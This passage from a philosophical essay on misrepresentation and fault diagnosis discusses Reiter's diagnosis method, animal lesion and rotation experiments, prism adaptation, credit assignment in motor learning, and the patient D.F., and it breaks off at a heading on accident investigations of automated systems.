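When several components may be faulty, a single measurement can refute all the current diagnoses. In Reiter's example, three multipliers each compute 3 × 2. One adder sums the first two products and another sums the last two, so both should give 12, but the first gives 10. Two of the four diagnoses, the first multiplier alone and the first adder alone, predict that the middle multiplier's output is 6. The other two, the middle multiplier together with either the third multiplier or the second adder, predict 4. A measurement of 5 would refute all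 four and leave four new diagnoses, each with three faulty components.

Diagnosing a fault in one component also does not show that the others work. If the car's sensor outputs 0 with an obstacle ahead, only the sensor is diagnosed as faulty, because its error is enough to explain what happened. But the classifier did not receive a 1 on this occasion, so the failure does not show whether it can recognise one. A mechanic who replaced the sensor without testing anything else might see the car fail again.

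Faults can leave no trace in behaviour. If the sensor misses the obstacle and a broken classifier outputs "obstacle" anyway, the car brakes as it should, but only by luck, like the hoverfly that the wind turned to the right heading. The observed behaviour is then consistent with every component working normally, so the only diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that no component is identified as faulty.

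### What the description has to supply

Reiter's method requires a description of how a system's parts should behave. Without one, the fact that a car didn't brake doesn't conflict with anything. If the description conflicts with the observation no matter which components are assumed to be faulty, no diagnosis exists and the description needs correcting.

We can learn more from behaviour if we know how the parts can fail. In its basic form, the method lets an abnormal component do anything. But if engineers know that the sensor can fail only by always outputting 1, they can add this to the description and rule out the sensor as the sole cause of a failure to brake.

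"Abnormal" also means only that a component departs from its description, so the word doesn't distinguish a damaged part from a sound one in bad surroundings. Suppose the sensor misses an obstacle in thick fog. The description above doesn't mention weather, so the sensor counts as abnormal even though nothing in it is broken. If the description requires the sensor to detect obstacles only in clear air, missing this one is consistent with every part being normal, and the diagnosis is empty. Similarly, whether the frog's eyes count as abnormal in the pellet case depends on whether their description mentions food or only small, dark, moving things. Whoever writes the description has to decide which conditions to include before the method can be applied to the car in the fog.

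## Animal experiments that change one part at a time

Biologists can change one part of an animal and leave the rest alone, so they can learn more than someone who only watches it. They have rotated eyes in their sockets, bent the light on its way to the eye, destroyed small groups of cells and made single neurons fire. They then know what they changed, but still have to work out which part of the altered animal is in error.

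### Toads that strike at anything that moves

The common toad turns towards a small dark stripe that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but ignores the same stripe when it stands upright and moves sideways. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert summarises the experiments on this preference that he and his colleagues began in the early 1960s. They moved dark shapes in a circle around a toad and counted how often it turned towards them. Within limits, lengthening a shape in its direction of movement drew more turns, and lengthening it across that direction drew fewer.

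Neurons called T5.2 cells have the same preference. They are in the optic tectum, the main visual area of the toad's midbrain. Collier explains that they receive excitation from other tectal cells and inhibition from cells in the neighbouring pretectal thalamus. The inhibiting cells respond most to large things and to things that extend across their direction of movement. An upright stripe therefore produces enough inhibition to cancel the excitation, but a worm-like stripe produces little.

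Ewert's team recorded from single T5.2 cells in freely moving toads. When a worm-like stripe of 2.5 by 20 millimetres entered a cell's part of the visual field, the cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the peak. When the stripe was upright, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. The team then used a second electrode to destroy tissue in the pretectal thalamus on the same side. Afterwards, the same cell fired a strong burst at the upright stripe, and the toad turned towards it. Toads with this damage treat anything that moves as prey, including large objects that would make a healthy toad flee. They even snap when the only movement is the shift of the scene across their retinas.

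This case is the clearest candidate for a misrepresentation that results from a malfunction. The damaged part normally inhibits the T5.2 cell, so we know how the damage could have changed the signal. The team had recorded the same cell when the toad was healthy, and the abnormal burst came before the movement. The toad also turned towards the stripe, so its aim seems to have been accurate. Philosophers dispute whether such signals mean "food" or only "worm-like thing", but the signal would be wrong either way, because an upright stripe is neither.

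An electric current destroys both the cells in a region and the nerve fibres passing through it, so the lesion might have interrupted some other pathway. But kainic acid, which kills cells and spares passing fibres, had the same effects. Cutting the connections between the pretectal thalamus and the tectum did too.

Ewert reports that after the lesion, the cell no longer distinguished the worm-like stripe from the upright one. This suggests that the lesion did more than make the toad readier to strike, which in signal detection terms would be a lower criterion with the same sensitivity. The cell did fire more strongly after the lesion, but if its sensitivity were unchanged, it should still have distinguished the stripes. (A cell firing at its maximum rate for both stripes would also show no difference, so that possibility would need to be ruled out.) In contrast, stimulating the caudal ventral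 striatum, a forebrain area, changes readiness alone. It makes an inattentive toad respond to prey but doesn't make it hunt when there is none.

It is harder to say whether T5.2 cells belong to seeing or to acting. They send fibres to the motor neurons of the jaw and tongue. In a toad that isn't ready to catch prey, they respond only weakly to a worm-like stripe, though still more than to an upright one. So their firing depends on the toad's readiness as well as on the stripe's shape. Millikan has proposed that some simple signals are both descriptions and commands, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations. If T5.2 firing is such a signal, the lesion made the same firing both a false description and a bad command, and we can't assign the error to seeing or acting alone.

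The lesion probably removed more than inhibition. Electrical stimulation of the pretectal thalamus makes a toad avoid or flee, so destroying the region may also remove what the toad needs to recognise danger. A lesioned toad that approaches a large object may therefore have a false prey signal and lack a predator signal.

Undamaged toads can behave much the same way. If an experimenter regularly feeds a toad by hand, the toad loses its selectivity and may try to catch large moving things such as the hand. Ewert reports that inactivating a forebrain area involved in learning, the posterior ventromedial pallium, restores selectivity. For a hand-fed toad, a moving hand is a good sign of food, so striking at it may not be a mistake. Someone who saw only the strike could not tell this toad from one with a lesion.

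Healthy toads can also be wrong about where to strike. When a worm-like black stripe moves across a white background, they snap at its leading end. When the stripe is white and the background is black, they snap at its trailing end and usually miss, because the stripe has moved on. Ewert attributes both responses to the toads' sensitivity to dimming, which occurs at the front of a moving black stripe and at the back of a white one. The toad strikes where the dimming is, so its aim matches the signal. When the toad misses, the signal is false only if it represents the position of the prey rather than that of the dimming.

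### Sperry's rotated eyes

In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry produced much larger errors of aim by surgically rotating the eyes of newts and frogs 180 degrees in their sockets. The animals then struck downwards when he held a lure above them and turned to the rear when he held it in front. The errors did not diminish with time.

In other animals, Sperry turned the eye and also cut the optic nerve. Amphibian optic nerves grow back, and when sight returned, the animals' strikes were wrong in the same way. He concluded that each fibre had grown back to its original place in the brain, even though this left the animal unable to catch anything. If experience had guided the regrowth, we would expect the fibres to have formed connections that suited the eye's new position.

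It is hard to say what is wrong with such an animal, because each part seems to work as it did before. The retina responds to light, the fibres carry its signals to the usual places in the tectum, and the muscles respond as usual to activity there. Only the relation between places on the retina and directions in the world has changed. If the signal means that there is prey below, it is false when the lure is above. If it means only that light from something prey-like has fallen on a certain patch of retina, it is true, but the link from that patch to the muscles no longer suits the position of the eye. The strike alone gives no reason to prefer either description, since a surgeon could in principle have produced the same strike by leaving the eye alone and reversing the connections to the muscles.

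Other behaviour helps to exclude a purely motor fault. Animals normally turn to follow a background that moves around them, and Sperry's animals turned the wrong way. A single change before the visual signals branch explains both errors more simply than separate changes in striking and following. The same reasoning applies to the car whose warning light and controller depend on one classifier. A correct strike at something that touched the animal's skin would be further evidence that its motor machinery was sound.

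Sperry also changed the link and left the eyes in their normal position. He joined each optic nerve to the side of the brain that usually serves the other eye. Frogs with crossed nerves responded to things on one side as if those things were on the other. A half-turn of the eye reverses up and down as well as front and back, so the two operations lead to different patterns of error. An investigator who knew the possible operations could work out which one a frog had undergone by observing enough of its strikes.

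Even then, whether anything malfunctions depends on how we divide the animal into parts. A rotated eye is healthy and would work perfectly if someone turned it back. But if the part is the whole visual system, including how the eye sits in its socket, its own makeup prevents it from locating prey, which is a malfunction on Millikan and Garson's definition.

### Chicks in prism goggles

In *Space Perception in the Chick* (1956), the psychologist Eckhard Hess described an experiment that shifted what chicks saw without altering their eyes. Some chicks wore goggles whose prisms moved the image about seven degrees to one side, and others wore goggles with flat lenses. Hess let them peck at a brass nail set in modelling clay, so that every peck left a dent.

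At one day old, the chicks' pecks left widely scattered dents, around the nail for the chicks with flat lenses and to one side of it for those with prisms. A few days later, the dents in both groups were much closer together, but those of the chicks with prisms were still centred about as far to one side of the nail.

The chick's pecks can scatter because it sees the nail imprecisely or because it controls its head imprecisely, and Hess's measurements don't distinguish between these causes. The prisms caused the offset, and there is nothing wrong with the chick. Its situation is like that of the woman in the staircase illusion. If the chick's visual signal is about the nail, it misrepresents the nail's position. If the signal is about the direction from which light enters the eye, it is true, and the peck fails because the prisms bent the light from the nail.

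Hess took the persistent offset as evidence that the link between seeing and pecking is innate and that chicks can't correct it. This conclusion was probably too strong. In 1968 Rossi reported in *Science* that newly hatched chicks did adapt to sideways displacement, and that they erred in the opposite direction after the prisms came off. The prisms no longer shifted the light, so this second error must have come from a change inside the chick. But the change could be in where the chick sees the nail or in how it moves its head to reach a given place. Experiments on prism adaptation in people separate these possibilities better.

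### Hunting with no prey

A zebrafish larva starts a hunt by swinging both eyes inwards, a movement it makes only when hunting. Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019), in *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, looked for the neurons that trigger hunting. They held larvae in gel with their eyes and tails free, showed them small moving spots and imaged their neural activity. A larva sometimes hunts a spot and sometimes ignores an identical one, so the researchers could compare brain activity between trials with the same stimulus. Some neurons responded to the spot whether or not the larva hunted it. Others hardly responded to the spot but became active when a hunt began, and many of these were in the pretectum, a region just in front of the tectum.

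The team then gave one pretectal neuron in each of 70 larvae a protein that made the neuron sensitive to blue light, and let the larvae swim freely with no prey in the water. The light set off hunts in 23 larvae. The eyes converged, the larva turned and swam as if pursuing something, and some hunts ended with a capture swim and an opening of the jaw. These 23 larvae hunted on a median of 18.1% of trials with the light on and on none with it off. None of 16 larvae without the protein hunted in response to the light.

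| | One neuron | The group of pretectal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Larvae | 23 that responded, swimming freely | 7, held in gel |
| Light, in milliwatts per square millimetre | 0.44 | 21.1 |
| Trials with a hunting response | 18.1% (median) | 55% (mean) |
| Delay before the response | About 4 seconds | About 0.08 seconds |

Stimulating the whole group worked faster and more often, but the light was also almost 50 times as bright. In a preliminary test, brighter light on a single neuron in a blind larva made hunts more frequent, but never brought the average delay below two seconds. So the number of active neurons probably matters as well as the brightness.

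Destroying these neurons had the opposite effect. Antinucci and colleagues killed about 90% of the labelled cells in 14 larvae, which then started fewer hunts, hunted for a shorter time and ate less. They still swam at the usual speed, fled from looming shapes and followed moving gratings, so they had not become weak or blind. Killing a similar number of cells in the neighbouring thalamus changed none of these behaviours.

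Antinucci and colleagues conclude that the neurons form a command system, which starts the hunt after other neurons have recognised the prey. If so, a larva that hunts when its pretectal neurons are stimulated need not be seeing prey that isn't there. The stimulation starts its movements without the usual visual signal, much as a tap below the kneecap makes a leg kick, so any error is in its action rather than its perception.

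However, 9 of the 23 effective neurons send their fibres to the tectum, which contains cells that recognise prey. Stimulating one of these 9 might produce a false signal of prey there, and the larva would then be responding sensibly to it. The other 14 send their fibres to motor areas further back in the brain, and the hunts they set off were very similar, so a false signal in the tectum doesn't seem necessary for a hunt. Recording from the tectum's prey-recognising cells during stimulation would be a more direct test.

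The team also set off hunts by stimulating the front of the tectum. This worked in 29 of 30 larvae born without a connection from eye to brain, and in 13 of 30 sighted ones. Tectal stimulation became much less effective when the team destroyed the pretectal neurons, which suggests that the tectum acts through them. If the stimulated tectal cells normally recognise prey, these hunts do involve a false signal. Collier likewise holds that making a toad's T5.2 cells fire with an electrode causes a misrepresentation. Two larvae could therefore hunt in much the same way with no prey present, one because of a false perceptual signal and the other because of a command that no perception prompted.

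Steering a hunt seems to be partly separate from starting it. The turns that began the artificial hunts were mostly at the small end of the range for real ones, and Antinucci and colleagues suggest that the tectum normally supplies the steering. In *Retinotectal circuitry of larval zebrafish is adapted to detection and pursuit* (2020), destroying certain cells in the tectum made larvae turn right more often and left less often in response to prey, which is consistent with that suggestion.

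Newer work supports placing the pretectal neurons on the motor side. *Subsets of extraocular motoneurons produce kinematically distinct saccades during hunting and exploration* (2025) examined 12 of these neurons in electron-microscope images and found that they connect directly to cells that control the eye muscles. *Eat, flee, freeze* (2025), a commentary on an imaging study by Zhao, Tong and colleagues, discusses larvae that hunt one kind of moving stimulus and freeze at another. Some visual neurons respond to both, so their activity alone can't determine which behaviour follows. Pretectal neurons may supply the missing information about prey but, as the commentary notes, such imaging doesn't prove causality.

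### What magnetic bacteria do

In Dretske's example, magnets alone guide the bacterium to oxygen-free water. Microbiologists now think that the magnets only align the cell with the field, and that a separate response to oxygen determines which way it swims along that line. Many species also prefer a low level of oxygen to none, and gather in a thin band where the oxygen runs out.

Frankel and colleagues separated the effects of oxygen and the magnetic field in *Magneto-aerotaxis in marine coccoid bacteria* (1997). They let bacteria form a band in a tube with more oxygen at one end, then reversed the field. In one species the band stayed where it was, because these cells swim either way along the field and turn back if the oxygen level gets worse. In another, the band broke up because cells with too much oxygen swam towards even more, and cells with too little swam towards even less. Reversing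 the field again brought them back together.

Dretske's story therefore fits only the second species, whose cells are called polar because high oxygen makes them swim in a fixed direction relative to the field. Even in that species, the oxygen sensor correctly detects too much oxygen, and it's doubtful that the magnets are a sensor. The field turns the cell, alive or dead, as it would turn a compass needle. If no part of the bacterium uses the magnets' position as a signal, then the bar magnet doesn't produce a false signal, and the case resembles the rotten step.

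A defender of the example could reply that the swimming direction carries information about oxygen, and that the cell's propulsion uses this information. In *Polarity of bacterial magnetotaxis is controlled by aerotaxis through a common sensory pathway* (2014), Popp, Armitage and Schüler give evidence that the preferred direction depends on the machinery for responding to oxygen. If the bacterium has a representation, that machinery seems a better place to look for it than the magnets.

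Experimenters can also make a polar bacterium swim the wrong way by changing the cell instead of its surroundings. A brief, strong magnetic pulse can reverse the polarity of its magnets, so that it swims the wrong way even in the Earth's undisturbed field. Both a nearby bar magnet and a pulse may send a bacterium up into harmful oxygen, but only the pulse leaves it with a defect.

In some natural populations, it is harder to say which direction is wrong. The Earth's magnetic field slopes down towards the north in the northern hemisphere and towards the south in the southern. In the textbook account, polar bacteria in oxygen-rich water therefore swim north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern, which takes them down to water with less oxygen. But in *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere* (2006), Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards reported northern populations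 that swam south at high oxygen levels, which would take them up in open water. Bacteria of both polarities lived in the same water.

The south-seekers were too common for a defect to be the obvious explanation. The field may help them in some way that the textbook account omits, or their behaviour under the microscope may differ from their behaviour in the wild. Until biologists know which, we can't say whether a south-seeker that swims upwards has made an error. Philosophers can still stipulate a bacterium that behaves as Dretske described, but then they can't appeal to real bacteria to settle what its signals are for.

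### Limits of intervening on one part

Damage to one part usually has more than one effect. Notes on frogs from Serendip Studio report that damage to the optic nerve changed how the animals moved and rotated towards some locations, without making their responses less accurate. Someone who expected the damage to affect only where the frogs perceived their prey would have attributed the altered movement to the motor system.

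Results from one species may also fail to carry over to another. The pretectum restrains prey-catching in toads but appears to promote it in zebrafish. *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* (2014) suggests that the difference may reflect what each animal hunts, since toads select elongated objects and the larvae select small moving circles. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* (2017) also considers that researchers may have damaged different areas in the two animals. Either way, we can't predict from pretectal damage alone whether an animal will strike too often or too rarely.

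An intervention also doesn't establish the standard by which the altered animal's behavior counts as wrong. After the lesion, the circuit in Ewert's toad responds quite well to anything that moves. We call this a failure because we think the circuit is for picking out prey, or at least worm-like things. On the selected-effects account, the evidence for that function comes from the history of toads, which electrodes can't measure.

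In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan argues that scientists don't need this history. They observe that an animal succeeds at some task, propose a mathematical function that its brain computes, and show how computing it leads to success in the animal's normal environment. An adding machine given 57 and 43 should go into the state that stands for 100. If it goes into the state for 99, it has miscalculated. If severe damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned without calculating anything. On this account, the toad cell's burst at the upright stripe would be a miscalculation, because the wrong shape produced the cell's usual response to a worm-like stripe. Egan allows that a miscalculation can count as a special kind of malfunction.

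This works for the toad because we can see that healthy toads catch prey, so we know which success the theory has to explain. It doesn't yet work for the south-seeking bacteria because, although they evidently survive, it's unclear what swimming south does for them, and therefore what they would be getting wrong if they swam north.

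## How people's errors are traced to seeing, choosing or moving

Unlike chicks, people wearing prism goggles can say when a light looks straight ahead, or point straight ahead while blindfolded. These tests help show what has changed inside them. A person's nervous system has the same problem as the experimenter, because it has to adjust something after a miss, and the miss alone doesn't show what to adjust.

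### Pointing through prisms

*Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea, 2018) describes the usual experiment. Prism goggles shift what people see by, say, 10 degrees to the right, so at first they point too far right. They see where the finger lands and correct themselves over the next few trials. When the goggles come off, they point too far left. As with Rossi's chicks, this after-effect comes from a change inside the subject.

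When people first point at a target through prisms, the size of their miss is a poor guide to how far their vision is off. In a small experiment by Pochopien, Spang and colleagues (2017), reported in *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation*, the first miss was 71–72% of the optical shift in a lit room and 83–86% in the dark. They found that people in a lit room turn their heads towards the shift without noticing, so they don't allow for the turn when they point. The turn was about large enough to account for the difference between the miss and the shift.

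People can also correct the error in two ways. Suppose a rifle's telescopic sight is out of line with the barrel and every shot goes 10 degrees to the right. The shooter can aim 10 degrees to the left or realign the sight. People wearing prisms seem to do something like both. Re-aiming is quick and takes some thought, and mental arithmetic disrupts it. Realignment is slower and mostly automatic, and it causes most of the after-effect. If the experimenter increases the shift gradually, people can show an after-effect without ever making a measurable miss.

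To find out what has been realigned, researchers compare the results of several tests after the goggles come off. The table shows how each kind of change should affect those results after adaptation to a rightward shift.

| What has changed | Light that looks straight ahead | Pointing straight ahead, blindfolded | Pointing at a target with the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction in which things appear | Right of centre | Accurate | Too far left |
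| The felt position of the trained arm | At the centre | Too far left | Accurate |
| Only the person's deliberate aim | At the centre | Accurate | Accurate |

Early studies disagreed about whether adaptation to prisms transfers to the untrained hand. Hermann von Helmholtz found in the 1860s that it transferred fully, and concluded that his judgement of where he was looking had changed. In 1963 Harris found that it stayed with the trained hand, which suggests a change in the felt position of the arm. McLaughlin, Rifkin and Webster (1966), in *Oculomotor adaptation to wedge prisms with no part of the body seen*, showed how both could be right. Their 12 students partly adapted just by looking at a lit panel through prisms, which changed their judgement of where they were looking. When they could also see their hand, its felt position changed. The stage that changes therefore depends on what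 people can see while they adapt.

A change in the commands sent to the muscles is harder to isolate, because blindfolded pointing is a movement too. Asking people where their hand is avoids this problem. *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (2011) reports that people who learned a new reach from seeing their errors afterwards misjudged their hand's position by 8.8 degrees. People who learned from reward alone showed no significant change in where they felt their hand to be, although they too had learned to move differently.

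When Pochopien and colleagues tested people in the dark, most of the change was in the felt position of the trained arm, even though that had been correct all along and the prisms had made vision misleading. The adapted person points accurately because the target looks too far right and the arm feels too far right by a similar amount, so the two false representations cancel out. Checking only whether the finger reached the target would not reveal either error.

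Petitet and colleagues explain why a healthy nervous system might alter the sense that was correct. The best estimate of the hand's position combines sight and feeling, weighting each by its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. Suppose the hand looks 10 degrees to the right of where it feels, and the standard deviation of errors in feeling is twice that in sight. Sight then gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate puts the hand 8 degrees to the right of where it feels. Trusting sight more is sensible because it is usually the more reliable sense, but doing so causes errors when prisms shift what a person sees.

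Studies of brain damage haven't yet clearly matched these stages to brain regions. Damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, often weakens both correction and after-effect, whereas some people with parietal damage correct poorly but have a normal after-effect. But 43 patients with one inherited cerebellar disease also corrected poorly and had a normal after-effect, the pattern thought to come from parietal damage.

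### Blaming the body or the world

Suppose you throw a stone and it falls short. Either the stone is heavier or your arm is weaker than you thought. Berniker and Kording (2008), in *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization*, propose that the nervous system estimates how much of an error came from each source. Estimating here means keeping separate settings for the body and the world and changing both after an error, which need not involve conscious thought.

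In a version with one body setting, *b*, and one world setting, *w*, it works as follows:

1. Predict the result of the movement from *b* and *w*.
2. Find the error, *e*, which is the actual result minus the predicted one.
3. Change *b* by *K*<sub>b</sub> × *e* and *w* by *K*<sub>w</sub> × *e*.
4. Set each *K* by how variable that source is. If both sources could explain the error equally well, *K*<sub>b</sub> = B / (B + W + N) and *K*<sub>w</sub> = W / (B + W + N), where B and W are the variances of the body and world settings and N is the variance of the noise in the senses.

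This is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating uncertain estimates. The full model does the same for 13 settings of a two-jointed arm and its surroundings. Its one adjustable number, α, is the ratio of the world's uncertainty to the body's, both measured as standard deviations. A value of 0.4 fitted the experiments best, so in the model the body is more changeable than the world.

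With α at 0.4, W is 0.16 times B. If noise is negligible, the body gets 1/1.16, or 86%, of the blame and the world gets 14%. For a throw that fell a metre short, the next throws would change like this:

| Next throw | Correction |
|---|---|
| Right arm, same stone | 100 cm |
| Right arm, a different stone | 86 cm |
| Left arm, same stone | 14 cm |
| Left arm, a different stone | None |

A model that attributes errors only to the arm and one that attributes them only to the stone would predict the same first row, so practising one throw can't show which estimate a person has made. The other rows can, for the same reason that checking a second part that uses the same signal helps to locate a fault in a car.

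Published experiments with robots that push on the hand during reaching mostly agree with the model. When the robot pushed the untrained hand anticlockwise, people who had learned to resist that push with the other hand coped slightly better than beginners, and those who had learned to resist a clockwise push did worse. A small part of the learning had therefore gone into an estimate of the world, which the untrained hand also used. After-effects were smaller but still present when people let go of the robot's handle, as expected if most of the learning concerned the arm.

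Learning usually transfers from the dominant hand to the other, but not the other way. Berniker and Kording suggest that people are less certain about their non-dominant arm and so attribute even more of their errors to it. They lower α to 0.1 for that arm. In the simplified version, only 1% of the error is then attributed to the world, so almost no learning transfers to the dominant arm.

The model fits some experiments better than others. For reaching in a rotating room, its average error was 3.8 millimetres, compared with 10.0 for blaming only the world and 16.7 for blaming only the body. For reaching with a weight on the arm, its average error was 16.5 millimetres, barely better than the 17.3 for blaming only the world. The simulated room also had to rotate five times as fast as the real one. The results are stronger evidence that people divide the blame between the world and the body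 than they are for these particular numbers.

If the model is right, the participants' nervous systems mostly attributed the errors to the body, although robots and rotating rooms caused them and the participants' arms had not changed. This tendency may still be sound in ordinary life, because muscles tire every day and few people ever reach for things in a rotating room.

### A bad choice or a bad movement

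After an unrewarded action, a person also has to decide whether to choose differently next time. Someone who knocks over a cup of coffee while reaching for it has no reason to like coffee less. McDougle, Boggess and colleagues (2016), in *Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning*, tested whether people distinguish poor choices from poorly executed movements when they learn the value of two targets.

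One target paid out more often and the other paid more each time, so the two were worth the same on average. Twenty people chose by pressing a key and were told they had no control over whether a target paid. Another 20 chose by reaching for a target, with their hand hidden and a cursor showing where it had landed. They believed they would be paid only if they hit the target, but the computer had fixed every outcome in advance. When someone hit a target that was set not to pay, the computer secretly moved the cursor outside it.

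The participants who pressed keys preferred the safe target, while those who reached preferred the risky one. A third group reached without seeing a cursor and showed no clear preference.

One of McDougle and colleagues' explanations is a "gating" model. A target has a current value V. After each trial, the person compares V with the reward r and changes V by a fraction of the difference:

- after a hit, V becomes V + α<sub>hit</sub> × (r − V);
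- after a miss, V becomes V + α<sub>miss</sub> × (r − V).

These αs are learning rates, unrelated to Berniker and Kording's. Suppose a person values a target at 50 points, then misses it and earns nothing. The estimated value falls to 20 if α<sub>miss</sub> is 0.6, but only to 45 if α<sub>miss</sub> is 0.1 because the person blames the miss on a clumsy reach. People miss the risky target more often, so its estimated value gains most from a low α<sub>miss</sub>. The fitted α<sub>miss</sub> was high for people who pressed keys and low for those who reached and saw a cursor.

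The people reaching for the target made sensible choices given what they believed, but their explanation of the misses was often false. On trials with a shifted cursor, an error signal occurred even though they had hit the target, and questionnaires showed that they hadn't noticed the shift.

McDougle and colleagues then told some reachers that they had no control over where the cursor landed. This made no detectable difference with ten people in each group, which suggested that movement errors affect learning automatically. A later study by Parvin, McDougle and colleagues, *Credit Assignment in a Motor Decision Making Task Is Influenced by Agency and Not Sensory Prediction Errors* (2018), points the other way. "Agency" here means people's sense that the outcome depends on their own movements. People seem to discount misses that they attribute to their own movements, but it's less clear whether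 a low-level error signal or a belief about control is responsible.

The evidence from patients can also be read in more than one way. The cerebellum helps to compare the expected result of a movement with the actual one, so damage to it might stop people from recognising a miss as a bad movement. Ten people with cerebellar degeneration preferred the safe target in all three versions of the task, whereas ten healthy people of similar age showed the earlier pattern. The two groups differed significantly in the version with the cursor, but their responses to the change of task did not differ significantly (P = 0.23).

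Even if the difference is real, it may not come from a failure to tell bad movements from bad choices. People with cerebellar disease often move clumsily, and McDougle and colleagues note that this might make them choose more cautiously. *Beyond Motor Noise* (2019) argues that the damage may disturb how patients process reward, and cites a study in which cerebellar patients learned abnormally from reward in a task that needed only very simple movements. Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reinforcement learning and coding of prediction errors*, also report impaired learning from reward in such patients. If the damage does disturb reward processing, the patients have trouble learning from outcomes, whatever caused them.

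### D.F. and optic ataxia

The patient known as D.F. is the main reason to doubt that seeing is, as assumed so far, a single stage that both judgement and movement draw on. In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged visual areas on the outer side of both her occipital lobes. Afterwards she could see colours and textures but could no longer recognise objects by their shape.

Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues gave her a card and showed her a slot that they could turn to different angles. When they asked her to hold the card at the slot's angle, the angle she chose bore little relation to the slot's, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. They also showed her blocks of equal area but different widths. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap between them did not vary with the width, but when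 she reached out to pick the block up, the gap widened for wider blocks before she touched them. If she had to wait two seconds after the block disappeared from view, her grip no longer matched its width.

People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the upper part of the parietal lobe, have roughly the opposite problem. In 1988 Marie-Thérèse Perenin and Alain Vighetto described ten patients who reached to the wrong place for things they could see. The patients also often turned their hand wrongly when putting it through a slot, though they could say which way the slot was tilted. Weakness or poor eyesight could not explain the errors. Goodale and colleagues later compared D.F. with R.V., a patient with optic ataxia. R.V. could tell irregular, pebble-like shapes apart but placed her fingers badly when she picked them up, while D.F. grasped the shapes at sensible points but could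 not tell them apart.

Patients with optic ataxia show the opposite pattern to D.F. This counts against explaining her results by supposing that judging shape is harder than grasping, so that any damage to vision would affect judgement first. Milner and Goodale concluded that one visual pathway serves judgement and another guides action. On this view, the question of whether D.F. saw the slot's angle has no single answer, because information about the angle reached her hand but not her judgement.

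Critics have questioned how sharp the contrast is. People with optic ataxia make most of their errors with things at the edge of vision, and can do fairly well with things they look at directly. D.F.'s successes were with things she looked at directly, and when Constanze Hesse, Thomas Schenk and a colleague tested her at the edge of vision, her movements were impaired too. Some of the contrast may therefore have come from testing the patients in different parts of the visual field.

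Schenk also asked whether D.F.'s sense of touch was helping her. In 2012 he had her reach behind a mirror for an object she saw in it. Her grip matched the object's width when a real one stood behind the mirror, but not when nothing was there. He argued that she had been using the feel of earlier objects to correct her grip. Robert Whitwell, Goodale and colleagues replied with a version in which the hidden object was always the same width, so she couldn't learn the width of the one in the mirror by touch. Her grip still matched what she saw. She seems to need something to touch at the end of the reach, but she doesn't use touch to judge how wide to open her hand.

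The evidence from healthy people is weaker. A disc looks larger when small circles surround it, and in 1995 Goodale and colleagues reported that this illusion affected people's grip much less than their judgement. Volker Franz and others argued that the two tasks were not comparable. In 2016 a study of 144 people in several laboratories found that the illusion affected grip and judgement to a similar extent. It therefore seems likely that seeing for judgement and seeing for action can fail separately after brain damage, but unlikely that visual illusions generally leave healthy people's hand movements unaffected.

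### Errors that a system can detect

All these experiments depend on people being able to detect that something has gone wrong, although they often misidentify the cause. Some philosophers think that a system without this ability can't represent anything. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard requires that a representation can be wrong in a way the system itself can detect.

Bickhard objects that only an outside observer could apply theories such as Millikan's and Dretske's. To find out that its signal is false, a frog would have to compare the pellet with the evolutionary history of its signals, which it knows nothing about. He holds that a state can be true or false for the frog only if it can be in error for the frog. Otherwise we have described how the frog's cells function, but not what anything represents to it. He adds that a system that could not detect its own errors could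 not learn to represent anything new.

He also explains how a simple system could detect an error without already representing the world. One internal state indicates that an action is available and will lead to another specific internal state. If the system acts and doesn't enter that second state, the indication was false. The system can respond to this failure directly, without a description of what it should have found outside.

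In prism adaptation, for example, the expected position of the hand differs from the seen position, and this difference changes later movements even when people notice no miss. The participants don't have to know anything about optics or the history of their visual system. Bickhard requires much less here than Haugeland did with his constitutive skills, and people plainly meet Bickhard's requirement.

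A system can detect a failure without detecting which representation was false. Bickhard says that a failed interaction indicates that at least one of its presuppositions was false. Similarly, Reiter's conflict sets show that at least one of a group of a machine's components is faulty, without identifying which. People who adapt to prisms detect a real mismatch, then alter the felt position of their arm even though it was already accurate.

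Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, use error detection more cautiously, as evidence that a system has representations and of what their contents are. In their example, Alice waits for a bus because she doesn't know the service was cancelled the day before. Her behaviour is rational only if we suppose she has a false belief. They accept that failure alone doesn't prove misrepresentation, and find better evidence in systems that check an internal model against several sources of feedback. Such a system responds to whether its model is accurate, whereas a simple feedback loop may correct its output without doing so.

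The obvious objection to the strong demand is that an undetected error is still an error. If Alice gives up on the trip before the bus is due, she may never learn that it was cancelled, but she was still wrong about it. The same goes for Toribio's logician and St. Louis. Bickhard can reply that he requires only the ability to detect errors, not success every time, and that Alice could have found out by waiting.

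That reply deals with Alice, but not with the reachers whose cursor the computer moved. Their error signals wrongly indicated a miss when the hand had landed on the target. If being in error just meant that the system registers an error, those signals could not have been wrong. A further check might have exposed the trick, but that check could have been misleading too. Something other than the system's detection of an error must therefore make a representation false, such as a mismatch between where it represents the hand as being and where the hand is.

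Error detection may still be necessary for learning, and it can help an investigator decide what a signal represents. If a frog spat out pellets and then stopped snapping at them, we would have some reason to think that its signal represented food. Sperry's frogs never corrected their aim, so their behaviour gives us less evidence about what their signals represented, but their strikes still missed the lure.

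## Accident investigations of automated systems

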